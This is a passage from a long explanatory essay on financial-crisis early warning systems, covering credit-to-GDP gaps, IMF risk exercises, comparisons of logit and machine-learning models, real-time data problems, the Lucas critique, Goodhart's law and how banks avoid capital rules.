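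The credit-to-GDP gap measures the debt side of this. It is the ratio of private credit to GDP minus the ratio's long-run trend. If credit is 150 percent of GDP and the trend is 144 percent, the gap is 6 percentage points. The gap accumulates over several years of fast credit growth, whereas the credit indicator in the signals approach measured only one year's growth and predicted banking crises poorly.

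The trend comes from a standard method called the Hodrick-Prescott filter. If y is the actual ratio in each year and τ is the trend, the filter finds the trend that minimises

Σ(y_t − τ_t)² + λ Σ[(τ_{t+1} − τ_t) − (τ_t − τ_{t−1})]²

The first part increases when the trend moves away from the data, and the second when the trend changes slope. The number λ sets the balance between them. If λ is zero, the trend follows the data exactly and the gap is always zero. If λ is very large, the trend is almost a straight line. Economists usually set λ at 1,600 for quarterly data (Kauko and Tölö, 2020). The BIS researchers used 1,600 for annual data, which makes the trend much smoother, because they did not want a boom lasting several years to pull the trend up.

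They also calculated the trend one year at a time. To get the gap for 1995, they ran the filter on data up to 1995 and kept the last value of the trend. Economists call this a one-sided trend. It prevents the test from using information nobody had at the time.

### What did the gap show before 2008?

Borio and Drehmann (2009) updated the 2002 article and tested the indicator on the crisis. Their sample of 18 industrial countries included the United States and Britain, which the original signals approach had left out. They set the thresholds using 13 banking crises between 1980 and 2003 and applied them to 2004–08. The main version gave a signal when the credit gap was above its threshold and either property prices or share prices were far enough above trend.

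The chosen thresholds had the lowest noise-to-signal ratio among those that caught at least two thirds of the crises. Choosing the lowest ratio alone would have led to thresholds so high that the system caught only one crisis in 13, though it never raised a false alarm. A credit gap above 6 points, with property prices more than 25 percent above trend or share prices more than 60 percent above, caught nine of the 13 crises within three years, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.06.

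For the United States, the credit gap passed 6 points in 2001. Whether the whole system gave a signal depended on which house price index was used. With the Case-Shiller index for ten large cities, property prices were more than 25 percent above trend by 2004. With the official index, which fluctuated much less, they peaked at nearly 16 percent above trend in 2005. The official index would therefore have given a signal only at 15 percent, the lowest threshold that Borio and Drehmann considered.

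The table shows the results for 2004–08 at three sets of thresholds. It counts a crisis where, by January 2009, more than one large bank had failed or the government had put capital into more than one. Seven crises met this definition, the narrower of two. The last column covers the United States, Britain, Spain and Ireland. Its entries in the first two rows are derived from figures that Borio and Drehmann published on the riskiness of each country's bank lending.

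| Thresholds (credit gap; property or share prices above trend) | Crises caught, of 7 | Calm years with a signal | Noise-to-signal ratio | Signals among the four countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points; 15% or 40% | 4 | 35% | 0.62 | All four |
| 6 points; 20% or 60% | 2 | 18% | 0.62 | United States, Spain |
| 6 points; 25% or 60% | 1 | 4% | 0.27 | United States |

At the lowest thresholds, a regulator would have had a signal before the crisis for Britain, Ireland, France and Sweden. At the middle thresholds, only France and Sweden still had signals, even though Britain and Ireland both had severe banking crises.

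False alarms also became far more common. Between 1980 and 2003, thresholds in this range had given noise-to-signal ratios of at most 0.18. Borio and Drehmann point out that the later figures understate the indicator's performance. A signal in 2004 counted as a false alarm even if a crisis came in 2008, because it was more than three years early. The test also included few calm years. Spain counted as calm under the narrower definition, although many of its banks later needed rescuing.

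The results are less impressive when counted by country. At the lowest thresholds, ten of the 18 countries had a signal at some point between 2005 and 2007. Under the narrower definition of a crisis, four of those ten had one, as did three of the eight countries without a signal. Under a broader definition, which also counts countries that took measures such as guaranteeing bank debts, seven of the ten and seven of the eight had a crisis. The signals therefore did little to show which rich countries would be in trouble, which fits with Rose and Spiegel's failure to explain the differences between countries.

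The signals were more useful when compared with those of the past. In the calm years between 1980 and 2003, thresholds in this range had produced signals no more than 13 percent of the time. Ten of 18 countries had signals within three years, which was abnormal even allowing for the longer period. An economist watching the indicator could reasonably have concluded that rich countries as a group were at unusual risk.

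Part of the problem was that banks can lose money abroad. Germany and the Netherlands had no boom at home, but their banks had lent to countries that did. Borio and Drehmann tried to allow for this by calculating what share of each country's bank lending, at home and abroad, had gone to countries with a signal. Among the countries with no signal of their own, the share was between 30 and 48 percent for Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland, and between 5 and 14 percent for Canada, Italy and Japan. The first four had much more serious banking trouble than the other three. The result is encouraging, but it covers only seven countries, and they devised the calculation after the losses had appeared. They also had too little data to set a threshold for the share.

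### The trend changes as new data arrive

The gap for a given year depends on when an economist calculates it. Suppose credit reaches 150 percent of GDP and the trend calculated at the time is 140 percent, a gap of 10 points. If credit keeps growing for another decade, more of the earlier rise will count as part of the trend. The recalculated trend for the same year might be 148 percent, and the gap would shrink to 2 points. If credit collapses instead, the recalculated trend will be lower and the gap will grow.

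Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) measured these revisions for the United States and found that they were as large as the gap itself. The revisions arose mainly because the filter estimates the trend poorly at the end of the data, where it has no later years to compare with. Corrections to the credit and GDP statistics mattered less. In *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time*, they argued that such large revisions were a serious problem for a measure that regulators planned to use in setting bank capital requirements.

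The objection weakens Borio and Drehmann's test less than it might seem to. They used one-sided trends both to set the thresholds and to test them, so their results already include the errors that an economist would have made at the time. A poor estimate of how far credit is above its eventual trend can still be a useful signal if it tends to be high before crises. Edge and Meisenzahl's finding is a stronger reason not to rely on the exact size of the gap, because a regulator who saw a gap of 6 points in 2001 could not know whether later data would change it to 12 or zero.

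Economists can avoid the problem by measuring the growth of the credit-to-GDP ratio over five years instead of estimating a trend, since that figure changes only if the underlying statistics are corrected. *Measuring the Credit Gap*, a later study, found that this growth measure predicted crises more reliably than the filtered gap.

### Some indicator will always fit

After any crisis, researchers can find an indicator that would have predicted it. Tornell's equation, for example, seemed to forecast the Asian crisis but did poorly on the crises of 1998. Frankel and Saravelos considered choosing indicators in hindsight perhaps the most important problem in the field.

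A researcher who tests enough indicators can easily find one that flags the crisis countries by chance. Suppose a useless indicator flags a fifth of all countries at random. The chance that it flags the United States, Britain and Iceland is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. With 60 such indicators, all unrelated, the chance that at least one flags all three is 38 percent. With 200, it is 80 percent. Real indicators overlap, so testing more of them raises the chance by less than this, but researchers can also adjust the thresholds and the definition of a crisis, which creates more opportunities for a match.

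In 2009 the IMF tested its new method for advanced economies on 2006 data, and the method rated these same three countries as high-risk. This is weak evidence that the method could predict crises, because the staff had designed it with the benefit of hindsight, as the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office noted. Stronger evidence would have to include how many other countries the method rated as high-risk in 2006, and how often it would have raised false alarms in the 1990s. The evaluators still asked whether including advanced economies earlier might have given the IMF some clue that action was needed. That is plausible, since even a crude system would have made its economists look at American household debt and bank borrowing.

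Tests of existing methods gave mixed results. Borio and Drehmann report that Davis and Karim (2008) found that their own early warning indicators could not have predicted the crisis. Alessi and Detken (2008) tested indicators of costly booms in asset prices using only information available at the time. Some versions would have given persistent warnings before the crisis, but an economist in 2006 would have had to know which versions to trust.

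Frankel and Saravelos partly avoided this problem by choosing their indicators from earlier studies, so they could not pick whatever happened to fit 2008. They wrote their paper partly to answer the suspicion that indicators that work for one round of crises fail in the next, and the success of reserves as an indicator is evidence against it. But they still had to choose the dates and the measures of severity after the crisis, and their disagreement with Rose and Spiegel suggests that these choices affected the result.

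Warnings published before the crisis, such as Rajan's speech in 2005, do not have this problem. Borio and Lowe's indicator was also in print by 2002, which makes it a better test than anything designed later. In its original form, however, it gave no warning for any of the countries in trouble. It combined the credit gap with share prices alone, because property price data were too scarce. Share prices had peaked around 2000 and fallen sharply, so they were not far enough above trend in the years before 2008. The indicator had come close to signalling for the United States before that fall, when the credit gap reached 3.7 points against a threshold of 4.

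The version that gave a signal for the United States includes property prices, and Borio and Drehmann published it in March 2009. They had good reasons to add these prices, since Borio and Lowe had recognised their importance in 2002 and longer data series had since become available. They also set the thresholds using only data up to 2003. But by 2009 they knew that the crisis had started in housing, and they acknowledged that adding property prices was essential for this episode.

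An economist in 2006 would have had little reason to prefer the version with property prices to the one with share prices alone. On the crises from 1980 to 2003, the version with property prices did slightly better over one or two years. Over three years, it predicted nine of the 13 crises and the version with share prices alone predicted ten, with the same noise-to-signal ratio.

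## Do the models built since 2008 predict better?

Since 2008, economists have built early warning models for rich countries, and at least one simple model would have performed well on that year's crisis. This is an improvement on the models the IMF was running in 2006, which left these countries out. But most of the evidence comes from the 2008 crisis, which the builders of the new models already knew about.

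### The IMF's two exercises

In late 2008 the G20, a group of large economies, asked the IMF to set up an Early Warning Exercise with the Financial Stability Board, which represents central banks and financial regulators. Lipsky (2010) explained in *Forewarned Is Forearmed* that the G20 did so because analysts had seen danger signs before the crisis, but nobody had combined them into a warning governments could act on.

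According to the IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023), staff look twice a year for unlikely events that would do great damage, rather than try to predict crises. The exercise does not use a fixed procedure to produce a stated risk of crisis. The IMF usually leads on longer-term risks to economies and government finances, and the Board on near-term risks in regulation and supervision. They present their findings to senior officials at the IMF's spring and annual meetings. Lipsky wanted each warning to describe a plausible scenario, explain what would happen if governments did nothing, and give specific advice, which would address the complaint about "laundry lists" of risks.

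The IMF keeps the contents of the Early Warning Exercise confidential so that officials can speak frankly and nobody mistakes an unlikely scenario for its main forecast, so outsiders can't count how many of the scenarios came true. *Strengthening the Early Warning Exercise*, an article summarised by the Brookings Institution, argues that the exercise has fallen short of its potential, partly because the IMF and the Financial Stability Board have not taken full advantage of working together.

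The Vulnerability Exercise is closer to an early warning system. It began with 43 emerging markets and grew to cover 158 countries after the IMF added advanced economies in 2009 and low-income countries in 2011. Ahuja, Syed and Wiseman (2017), in *Assessing Country Risk*, explain that advanced economies had too few crises for the IMF to rely on one model, so its staff used separate models for different parts of the economy. The results were hard to combine or to compare with those for poorer countries.

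*How to Assess Country Risk* (Wiseman, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes the replacement, a set of models that applies the same crisis definitions to all IMF members. Separate models cover external crises, government finances, banking crises and deep recessions. The economists who work on each country still make the final assessment and may override the model's result.

### From single thresholds to random forests

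The IMF's new model of banking crises is a random forest, a machine-learning method that extends the idea behind the signals approach. It averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random selection of the data. A tree first splits the data at one threshold, such as whether a country's foreign debt exceeds 15 percent of GDP. It then splits each group at a new threshold, so high American interest rates might count as a danger only for countries with a lot of foreign debt.

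An economist using a logit model has to decide in advance which combinations of indicators to include, while a random forest searches for them. In the IMF's data, the risk of a crisis rose once foreign debt passed about 15 percent of GDP, and rose faster when American interest rates were high.

The model uses 31 variables and data on 117 countries from 1980 to 2017 to predict crises one to two years ahead. Wiseman and colleagues compared it with several other models, first in a backtest. They estimated each model on data up to 2000, predicted the next three years, then added a year of data and repeated the process. Since 2008 was the main banking crisis after 2000, this was close to a test on a single event. They therefore also used cross-validation, which means leaving out a block of years, estimating the model on all the others and predicting the missing block.

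The random forest came second in the backtest and first in cross-validation. Another method, the support vector machine, did very well in the backtest but was almost useless in cross-validation. If the IMF had relied on the backtest alone, it might have chosen a model that was good at predicting 2008 and little else. The signals approach, by then more than twenty years old, still beat the machine learning models and was the best predictor of sudden stops, in which foreign money abruptly stops flowing into an emerging market.

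Wiseman and colleagues also report that the model would have placed Iceland and Ireland near the top of the risk ranking by 2007. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was estimated with data that no economist could have had in 2007. To rate Iceland in that year, they removed Iceland's own data for 2006 to 2008 and estimated the model on everything else up to 2015, including the crises of 2007 and 2008 in other countries.

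### A simple model against machine learning

In *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018) compared a logit model with four machine-learning methods. Their data covered 22 banking crises in 15 advanced economies between 1970 and 2016. They used each method to predict whether a crisis would start between five and twelve quarters ahead. For the out-of-sample test, they re-estimated each model every quarter from mid-2005 to the end of 2016, using only earlier data.

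They scored the methods by relative usefulness. If missed crises and false alarms count equally, this simplifies to

usefulness = s − n

where s is the share of pre-crisis quarters with a signal and n is the share of calm quarters with a signal. A perfect system scores 1. A system that always or never gives a signal scores 0, and a negative score is worse than having no system. The table shows the results when every method could use all ten indicators.

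| Method | In-sample | Out-of-sample |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Single decision tree | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| Support vector machine | 0.93 | −0.19 |

The random forest was almost perfect on the data used to build it and worthless on new data. Beutel and colleagues blame overfitting, which happens when a model fits chance features of its sample along with the general pattern. Their 22 crises supply 171 pre-crisis quarters, but eight quarters before the same crisis look much alike, so a flexible method can memorise each crisis. The nearest-neighbours method, for example, classifies a quarter by finding the most similar quarters in the data used to build it. When the quarter being classified comes from that same data, the method will often find the quarter before or after it in the same country, which nearly always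 has the same outcome.

A score close to 1 is suspicious, because even a perfect model could not achieve it if crises are partly a matter of chance. In an example from Beutel and colleagues, the true risk of a crisis is 80 percent in half of all cases and 20 percent in the other half, and a forecaster who knows this gives a warning in the first half. One crisis in five will still occur in the low-risk half, and one calm case in five will fall in the high-risk half, so the highest possible usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

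The logit model's score of 0.61 is far above the early models' scores. The signals approach would have scored 0.10 in Berg and Pattillo's out-of-sample test. But that test covered currency crises in emerging markets, and the newer one was easier in some ways. Beutel and colleagues left out banking crises that came entirely from abroad because their model had no way to predict them, but a forecaster in 2006 could not have known which crises to leave out.

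The choice of indicators also mattered a great deal. The logit model scored 0.37 with only credit and asset prices, and 0.44 with only the current account, the real exchange rate and oil prices. With only growth, investment, inflation and interest rates, it scored −0.24, and every other method also scored below zero. Beutel and colleagues picked their indicators on economic grounds before running the comparison, which makes it less likely that they found a good set by luck. But they picked them about ten years after a crisis from which economists had learned to watch house prices and credit.

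Their logit model is at least easy to understand. In the whole sample, the chance of being in a pre-crisis quarter was just under 10 percent. A current account deficit one standard deviation larger than average added 4.5 percentage points. The same change in the credit-to-GDP gap added 3.8 points, in investment 3.6, in house prices 3.0 and in share prices 1.4. No single indicator came close to making a crisis likely, and the estimated probability never went above 90 percent.

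The ranking of the methods held up when Beutel and colleagues shortened the sample, measured the indicators differently or gave more weight to missed crises. The scores changed most when they replaced their list of crises with Laeven and Valencia's. The logit model with all ten indicators still had the highest usefulness, but many of the other results got worse. Economists still disagree about which events were crises and when they began, so a model's apparent accuracy depends partly on which list it is tested against.

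### Why do other studies favour machine learning?

In *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, by contrast, Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2021) found that most of the flexible machine-learning methods they tested predicted crises better out of sample than a logit model did. Their data covered 17 countries from 1870 to 2016.

The length of the sample is one likely reason. Flexible methods need many examples, and nearly 150 years of history contain many more crises than the 45 years that Beutel and colleagues used. The IMF got more examples by including over a hundred countries, and it also found that a random forest beat a logit model. Beutel and colleagues accept that machine learning might do better on larger data sets.

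The indicators differed as well. Along with credit growth, the best predictor in the long sample was the slope of the yield curve, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. When this gap is small or negative, banks that borrow for short periods and lend for long ones earn little. Bluwstein and colleagues found that a flat curve was most worrying when interest rates were low and credit was growing fast. Beutel and colleagues did not include a measure of the yield curve in their ten indicators, so their machine-learning methods could not detect this combination.

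Some other results in favour of machine learning probably owe more to how researchers tested the models than to how well the models predict. Alessi and Detken (2018) preferred a random forest, but Beutel and colleagues point out that they compared it with logit models by cross-validation alone. This can overstate the accuracy of a flexible method, because the crises of 2008 struck many countries at once. If the test holds back only some observations from that period, the model is trained on others that contain much of the same information. Leaving out whole blocks of years, as the IMF did, reduces the problem.

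Holopainen and Sarlin (2017) ran a proper out-of-sample comparison, in which most machine-learning methods beat the logit model. But more than 95 percent of their pre-crisis quarters fell in the test period, so the first models were trained on hardly any crises. Beutel and colleagues could train on nearly 60 percent of theirs from the start. They suspect this difference explains why the two studies' results differ, but they have not proved it.

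Extending the sample to the banking panics of the 19th century, or to poor countries in the 1980s, helps a model predict crises today only if the earlier crises had similar causes. The IMF did find that adding poorer countries improved its predictions for rich ones. For a central bank with a few decades of data on a few similar countries, the logit model still looks like the safer choice.

European central banks organised a broader comparison. Alessi, Antunes and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing different early warning systems*, tested nine models on the same task, using one list of banking crises and similar data. Warnings had to come one to five years before a crisis, because banks need time to raise more capital. The modellers also had to allow for delays in publishing statistics.

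Models that combined several indicators did considerably better than single indicators. A country can be in danger when credit, house prices and foreign borrowing are all slightly below their thresholds, but a system that checks them one by one will give no warning. Alessi and colleagues advised policymakers to use several methods rather than choose one.

They also asked for tests on crises before 2007, such as those in Denmark, Finland and Sweden around 1990, so that the results would not depend on a single event. The rules only required modellers to leave the tested crisis out of the data used for estimation. A model could therefore learn from 2008 and then "predict" 1991, which is easier than forecasting the next crisis from earlier ones.

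### Is a 40 percent risk high enough to act on?

In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) estimated the risk of a crisis without machine learning. They found that after credit and asset prices had both risen quickly for three years, there was a 40 percent chance that a financial crisis would begin within the next three years, compared with about 7 percent when neither had grown unusually fast.

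Advisor Perspectives' *Financial Crises Are Predictable* (2022) summarises the method. The data cover 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. A country enters the "red zone" for business lending if its three-year growth in credit to companies is in the top 20 percent of the sample and its growth in share prices is in the top third. The study also examined household credit and house prices. Borio and Lowe proposed the same basic combination of credit and asset prices in 2002, but had far fewer crises to test it on.

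Robin Greenwood called the 40 percent figure "an enormous number" in Harvard Magazine's *Predicting Financial Crises* (2021). It is high compared with the earlier study by Reinhart and colleagues, in which a signal from the best single indicator meant a 24 percent chance of a banking crisis, though over a different time window. But the 40 percent figure is an in-sample result, and its thresholds depend partly on the years after 2008.

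A 40 percent risk also means that in six cases out of ten, no crisis follows within three years. If the risk is the same in each year, it is about 16 percent annually. A finance minister who restricted lending because of this signal would probably face an election before anyone could tell whether the decision was right.

Under the cost rule, a warning at a 40 percent risk is worthwhile if a missed crisis costs more than 1.5 times as much as a false alarm. At 7 percent, it would have to cost more than 13 times as much. Only the damage that the government could have prevented counts, so the first condition is harder to meet than the total cost of a banking crisis suggests. Suppose a crisis would cost 20 percent of a year's GDP, and forcing banks to hold more capital would prevent a quarter of that, or 5 percent of GDP. The measure would be worth taking if it cost less than 2 percent of GDP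 at a 40 percent risk, or less than 0.35 percent at a 7 percent risk.

A 40 percent risk of a crisis easily justifies inspecting banks more closely and probably justifies higher capital requirements, but it might not justify raising interest rates enough to cause a recession. VoxEU's *Predictable financial crises* argues for acting early and notes that regulators now have more suitable tools than before 2008, such as capital requirements that they can raise during a boom and limits on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house.

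### Forecasters have worse data than researchers

A researcher who tests a model on 2006 usually downloads today's figures for 2006. Statistical offices may have revised these several times, so they can differ from the figures a forecaster had at the time. *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* (Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the forecast for 2012 was 4.5 when first made in 2011 and 0.2 a year later. The first official figure, published in 2013, was −2.3, and by 2015 it had been revised to −6.9.

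They measured how much this matters for currency crises in eight emerging economies, four in Latin America and four in central and eastern Europe. They estimated their models on data up to 2009 and tested them on 2011 to 2014, once with the figures available in June 2015 and once with early estimates, mostly forecasts published in January of the year in question.

| Model | Data | Crises caught, of 6 | False alarms |
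|---|---|---|---|
| Signals approach, current account | Revised | 4 | 7 |
| Signals approach, current account | Early | 1 | 7 |
| Logit | Revised | 5 | 11 |
| Logit | Early | 3 | 2 |

With the early figures, the current account indicator missed three more crises at the threshold shown here and raised the same number of false alarms. Boonman and colleagues suggest that forecasts tend to smooth out the extremes that an early warning system needs to detect.

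They conclude that the logit model also did worse with early data than with revised data. With early data it missed two more crises but gave nine fewer false alarms, so their conclusion holds only for someone who considers a missed crisis more than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The test included only six crises, so one or two different outcomes could change the result.

The test may also understate the problem. No early estimates existed for some of the logit model's indicators, including government debt, bank credit and the money supply, so Boonman and colleagues used later figures for these in both versions.

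Many apparently realistic tests also rely on data that were revised later. Alessi and Detken acknowledged in 2011 that their test of asset price booms used the latest revised series. Wiseman and colleagues estimated the IMF's newer model for government finances on data up to 2007, and it gave Greece a 13 percent risk of a fiscal crisis in 2009, very high for an advanced economy. But some of the Greek figures they used were later revisions.

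### Do markets recover more slowly before a crash?

All these models are based on past crises, which are few and differ from one another. Another approach uses an idea from the study of ecosystems and the climate. As a system approaches a tipping point, it may take longer and longer to recover from small shocks, which scientists call critical slowing down. In principle, an observer could detect this without having seen an earlier collapse.

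A simple equation shows how it works. Let x be the distance of some quantity from its normal level, and suppose that each day

x_{t+1} = a·x_t + e_{t+1}

where e is a new random shock and a is the share of yesterday's disturbance that remains today. If a is 0.5, only 3 percent of a shock is left after five days. If a is 0.9, 59 percent is left. Because old shocks then pile up on top of new ones, the variance of x also grows. It equals the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − a², so it is 1.3 times that variance when a is 0.5 and 5.3 times when a is 0.9. The warning signs are therefore a stronger correlation between one day's value and the next, and larger swings.

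Market prices may well not show this pattern clearly. If a share price reliably drifted back to normal after each shock, traders could profit by buying after every fall, and their buying would remove the drift. The correlation might then stay low even as banks became more fragile. Larger swings alone are ambiguous, since they may only reflect more dramatic news. A large enough shock can also bring down a system that was still recovering quickly from small ones.

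### The bank failures of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank in California lost money on long-term bonds as interest rates rose. In March 2023 its depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank failed within days. Later that month the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, one of the two large banks that IMF specialists had worried about in 2007.

A model like the IMF's could easily have missed the first of these failures. It uses annual data to estimate a whole country's risk of a banking crisis, and none of its 31 variables directly measures losses on bonds or how quickly depositors could leave. One of them, the ratio of loans to deposits, can look reassuring when a bank has put its depositors' money into bonds instead of loans. Wiseman and colleagues had warned that a model trained on past crises cannot predict one that spreads in a new way. But losses on bonds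 and runs by depositors are both old problems, so if the model missed this failure, it would be more because of what it measured than because the event was new.

Not every bank failure should count as a missed crisis, because the model predicts only severe trouble across a country's banking system. A better test would be how the Vulnerability Exercise rated the United States and Switzerland in 2022. According to Ahuja and colleagues, the IMF does not publish the results because they could move markets, although the results influence its public reports. Outside researchers therefore can't check whether either country had a high rating, or how many other countries had the same rating and no trouble.

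## Do indicators stop working once regulators and banks respond to them?

An early warning system is only useful if people act on it, but their actions can change the indicator's relationship to crises. If a government acts on a signal and prevents a crisis, a good indicator will appear to have raised a false alarm. Banks may also rearrange their business to keep a measure looking healthy, which actually makes the indicator less reliable. Economists have known about both problems since the 1970s, but they have much less evidence of how often either has undermined an early warning system.

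### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976), the American economist Robert Lucas attacked the practice of using a model estimated on past data to predict the effects of a new policy. He wrote such models in the form

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, e_t)

where y describes the state of the economy, x includes the government's policies, and e stands for random shocks. θ is a set of numbers estimated from the past, such as how much of an extra dollar of income households spend. Economists kept θ fixed, put in a different policy, and calculated the result. Lucas objected that θ reflects decisions people made under the old policy. A new policy gives them reason to decide differently, so θ will change as well.

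One of his examples was the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. In his model, a producer who sees the price of his goods rise can't tell whether demand for them has grown or all prices are rising. He increases output only to the extent that he thinks the rise is special to him, which depends on the fraction

τ² / (σ² + τ²)

τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general price level, and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If both are 1, the fraction is 0.5. Suppose the government tries to raise output with erratic bursts of inflation, which increases σ² to 4. Producers learn that most price rises are general, and the fraction falls to 0.2. Surprise inflation now raises output by 60 percent less than the old data suggested.

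Lucas thought this problem was fundamental when comparing policies but "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasts, since forecasters keep adjusting their equations and θ usually drifts slowly. An early warning system falls between these two uses, because its forecasts are meant to change policy. Its builders also can't adjust it quickly. A growth forecaster can check her equation against new figures every quarter, but they may wait years for the next banking crisis.

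The builders of the early models knew that indicators might stop working once people responded to them. In their 1999 test, Berg and Pattillo warned that successful systems "might thus cease to work following publication", because governments or their creditors might react to the signals and avoid the crises. They called this a version of the Lucas critique. They also expected policymakers to respond to the most obvious indicators from the previous crisis. After Korea's crisis, for instance, a government might watch short-term foreign debt closely and pay less attention to weaknesses that had played no part in Asia.

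### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Charles Goodhart, who worked for many years at the Bank of England, proposed it at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank lists his paper on British monetary policy, *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted in 1984), as the first to mention the law.

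*Goodhart's law* (2018) describes how central banks began setting targets for the money supply in the early 1970s to control inflation. The money supply can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had had the most stable relation with national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and those for the chosen measures seemed to have broken down the most. Goodhart meant the law as a humorous aside, based on limited observation.

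The evidence was limited. Goodhart himself says that the oil shock and property crash of 1973–74 could have caused some of the breakdown. Selection may also have contributed. If a central bank compares five measures and picks the one with the best record, that record will often be partly due to luck. The chosen measure's performance will then tend to decline more than that of the others, even if nobody reacts to the target.

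The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law apply to different situations, although Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of Lucas's argument. The Lucas critique concerns relations estimated under an earlier policy. For example, if a central bank stops defending a fixed exchange rate, the estimated relation between its reserves and the risk of a currency crisis may no longer hold, even though nobody has tried to influence the level of reserves. Goodhart's law concerns measures that someone uses as a target. It would apply if the central bank borrowed dollars for a month to make its published reserves look larger.

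Goodhart notes that officials who have set a target may change their own behaviour to meet it, or overlook manipulation by the firms they regulate, so that they can claim success. The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

### When prevention looks like a false alarm

Suppose half of all signals would lead to a crisis if everyone ignored them. The authorities act on 60 percent of the signals, and their action succeeds 80 percent of the time. The share of signals followed by a crisis is then

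0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.26

The table shows what happens to 100 signals if the authorities choose at random which ones to act on.

| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authorities act** | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| **Authorities do nothing** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Total** | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Of the 74 apparent false alarms, 24 were crises that the authorities prevented. An outsider who sees only the bottom row would not know this and would conclude that about three signals in four are false alarms.

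Prevention makes the noise-to-signal ratio look worse too. Suppose there were also 900 cases without a signal, 90 of which ended in a crisis. If the authorities had ignored every signal, the ratio would have been 0.16. Because they intervened, it is 0.37, although the indicator is as informative as before. A modeller who re-estimated the system on these data would give the indicator less weight. If the authorities then stopped acting on it, crises would again follow half of its signals.

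An analyst can recover the indicator's true accuracy if someone has recorded which signals the authorities acted on. In the table, a crisis followed 20 of the 40 signals they ignored, which is the original rate of 50 percent.

This works only if the ignored signals were as serious as the others, and in practice authorities are likely to act on the most alarming ones. If the 60 signals they acted on carried a 60 percent risk of crisis and the other 40 carried a 35 percent risk, the average would still be 50 percent, but a crisis would follow only 35 percent of the ignored signals. The analyst would then underestimate the indicator. She would also need to know how alarming each signal looked when it appeared, so that she could compare signals that had looked equally alarming.

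### Can a system both predict and prevent crises?

*In Defense of Early Warning Signals* (Bussière, 2013), a working paper from the French central bank, calls this problem an "impossibility theorem". On this view, no system can both predict crises correctly and help to avoid them, because governments will use a reliable model to avoid the crises it predicts, and its predictions will then be wrong.

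Bussière replies that the argument assumes governments trust the models enough to act on them, but that the models have little credibility and tend to lose more as people forget the last crisis. After the crises in Argentina and Turkey in the early 2000s, few currency crises occurred for some years, and many researchers and institutions moved on to other work.

Governments may also have political reasons not to act on a warning they believe. Borrowing reserves, reforming banks and raising interest rates all have immediate drawbacks, while voters can't see a crisis that was prevented. In a 2000 study, Bussière and Christian Mulder added political variables to a standard early warning model and found that elections and unstable governments had a significant effect on currency crises.

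These points explain why a model could go on making accurate predictions, but they are an odd defence because they assume that governments fail to use it. Bussière accepts this, writing that if nobody heeds the signal, the prediction is correct but the crisis still happens. His better answer is to forecast that a crisis will follow unless the government takes a particular course of action. Preventing the crisis then does not contradict the forecast.

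A conditional forecast is harder to check, however. Once the government acts, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and a forecaster could claim every quiet year as a success. Bussière suggests looking across many cases. If governments were using a model successfully, there should be far fewer crises, the indicators should generally improve, and the model should fail to explain the crises that still occur. There would be no reason to expect fewer crises if the model had never worked.

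If banks had instead learned to keep an indicator low without becoming safer, crises should be as common as before, and more of them should occur without a warning signal.

### How banks avoid capital rules

Capital rules show how avoidance works. Regulators require banks to fund part of their assets with capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. International rules give each type of asset a risk weight, and a bank needs less capital for assets with lower weights.

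Suppose a hypothetical bank has $100 billion of assets and $4 billion of capital. If all its assets are loans with a risk weight of 100 percent, its capital is 4 percent of risk-weighted assets. If it sells the loans and buys securities with a risk weight of 20 percent, its risk-weighted assets fall to $20 billion and the ratio rises to 20 percent. Its leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets, stays at 4 percent. Either way, a 4 percent fall in the value of the assets would wipe out the capital.

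The higher ratio is justified if the securities are as safe as their weight implies. But the rule gives banks a reason to look for assets that are riskier than their weights suggest, since these usually pay more interest for the same amount of capital. Before 2008 many banks bought highly rated securities backed by subprime mortgages, and some kept assets off their balance sheets. Jón Daníelsson had stated the general problem in 2002, writing that "a risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes", a statement Bussière compares with Goodhart's law.

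In *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech at the Jackson Hole conference, the Bank of England economists Haldane and Madouros (2012) argued that the complex financial regulation of recent decades may be poorly suited to controlling crises, and that complex models are less robust than simple ones given the amount of data regulators can realistically have. Beutel and colleagues found the same weakness in machine-learning models of banking crises. According to a summary by the website Investment Office, Haldane wanted regulators to be more sceptical of banks' own risk models and proposed giving the leverage ratio the same standing as risk-weighted capital.

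A leverage ratio is harder to improve by switching assets, but banks could exploit it too. It requires the same capital for a government bond as for a speculative loan, so a bank that had to meet only this ratio would have a reason to choose the loan. There is a good case for using a risk-weighted capital ratio as well, because replacing safe bonds with risky loans lowers that ratio, while loading up on assets with low risk weights lowers the leverage ratio.

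### Can a forecaster correct for manipulation?

*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) shows that a forecaster can sometimes undo the effects of data manipulation. In its model, the forecaster publishes a formula for scoring people or firms, who can then alter their data at a cost.

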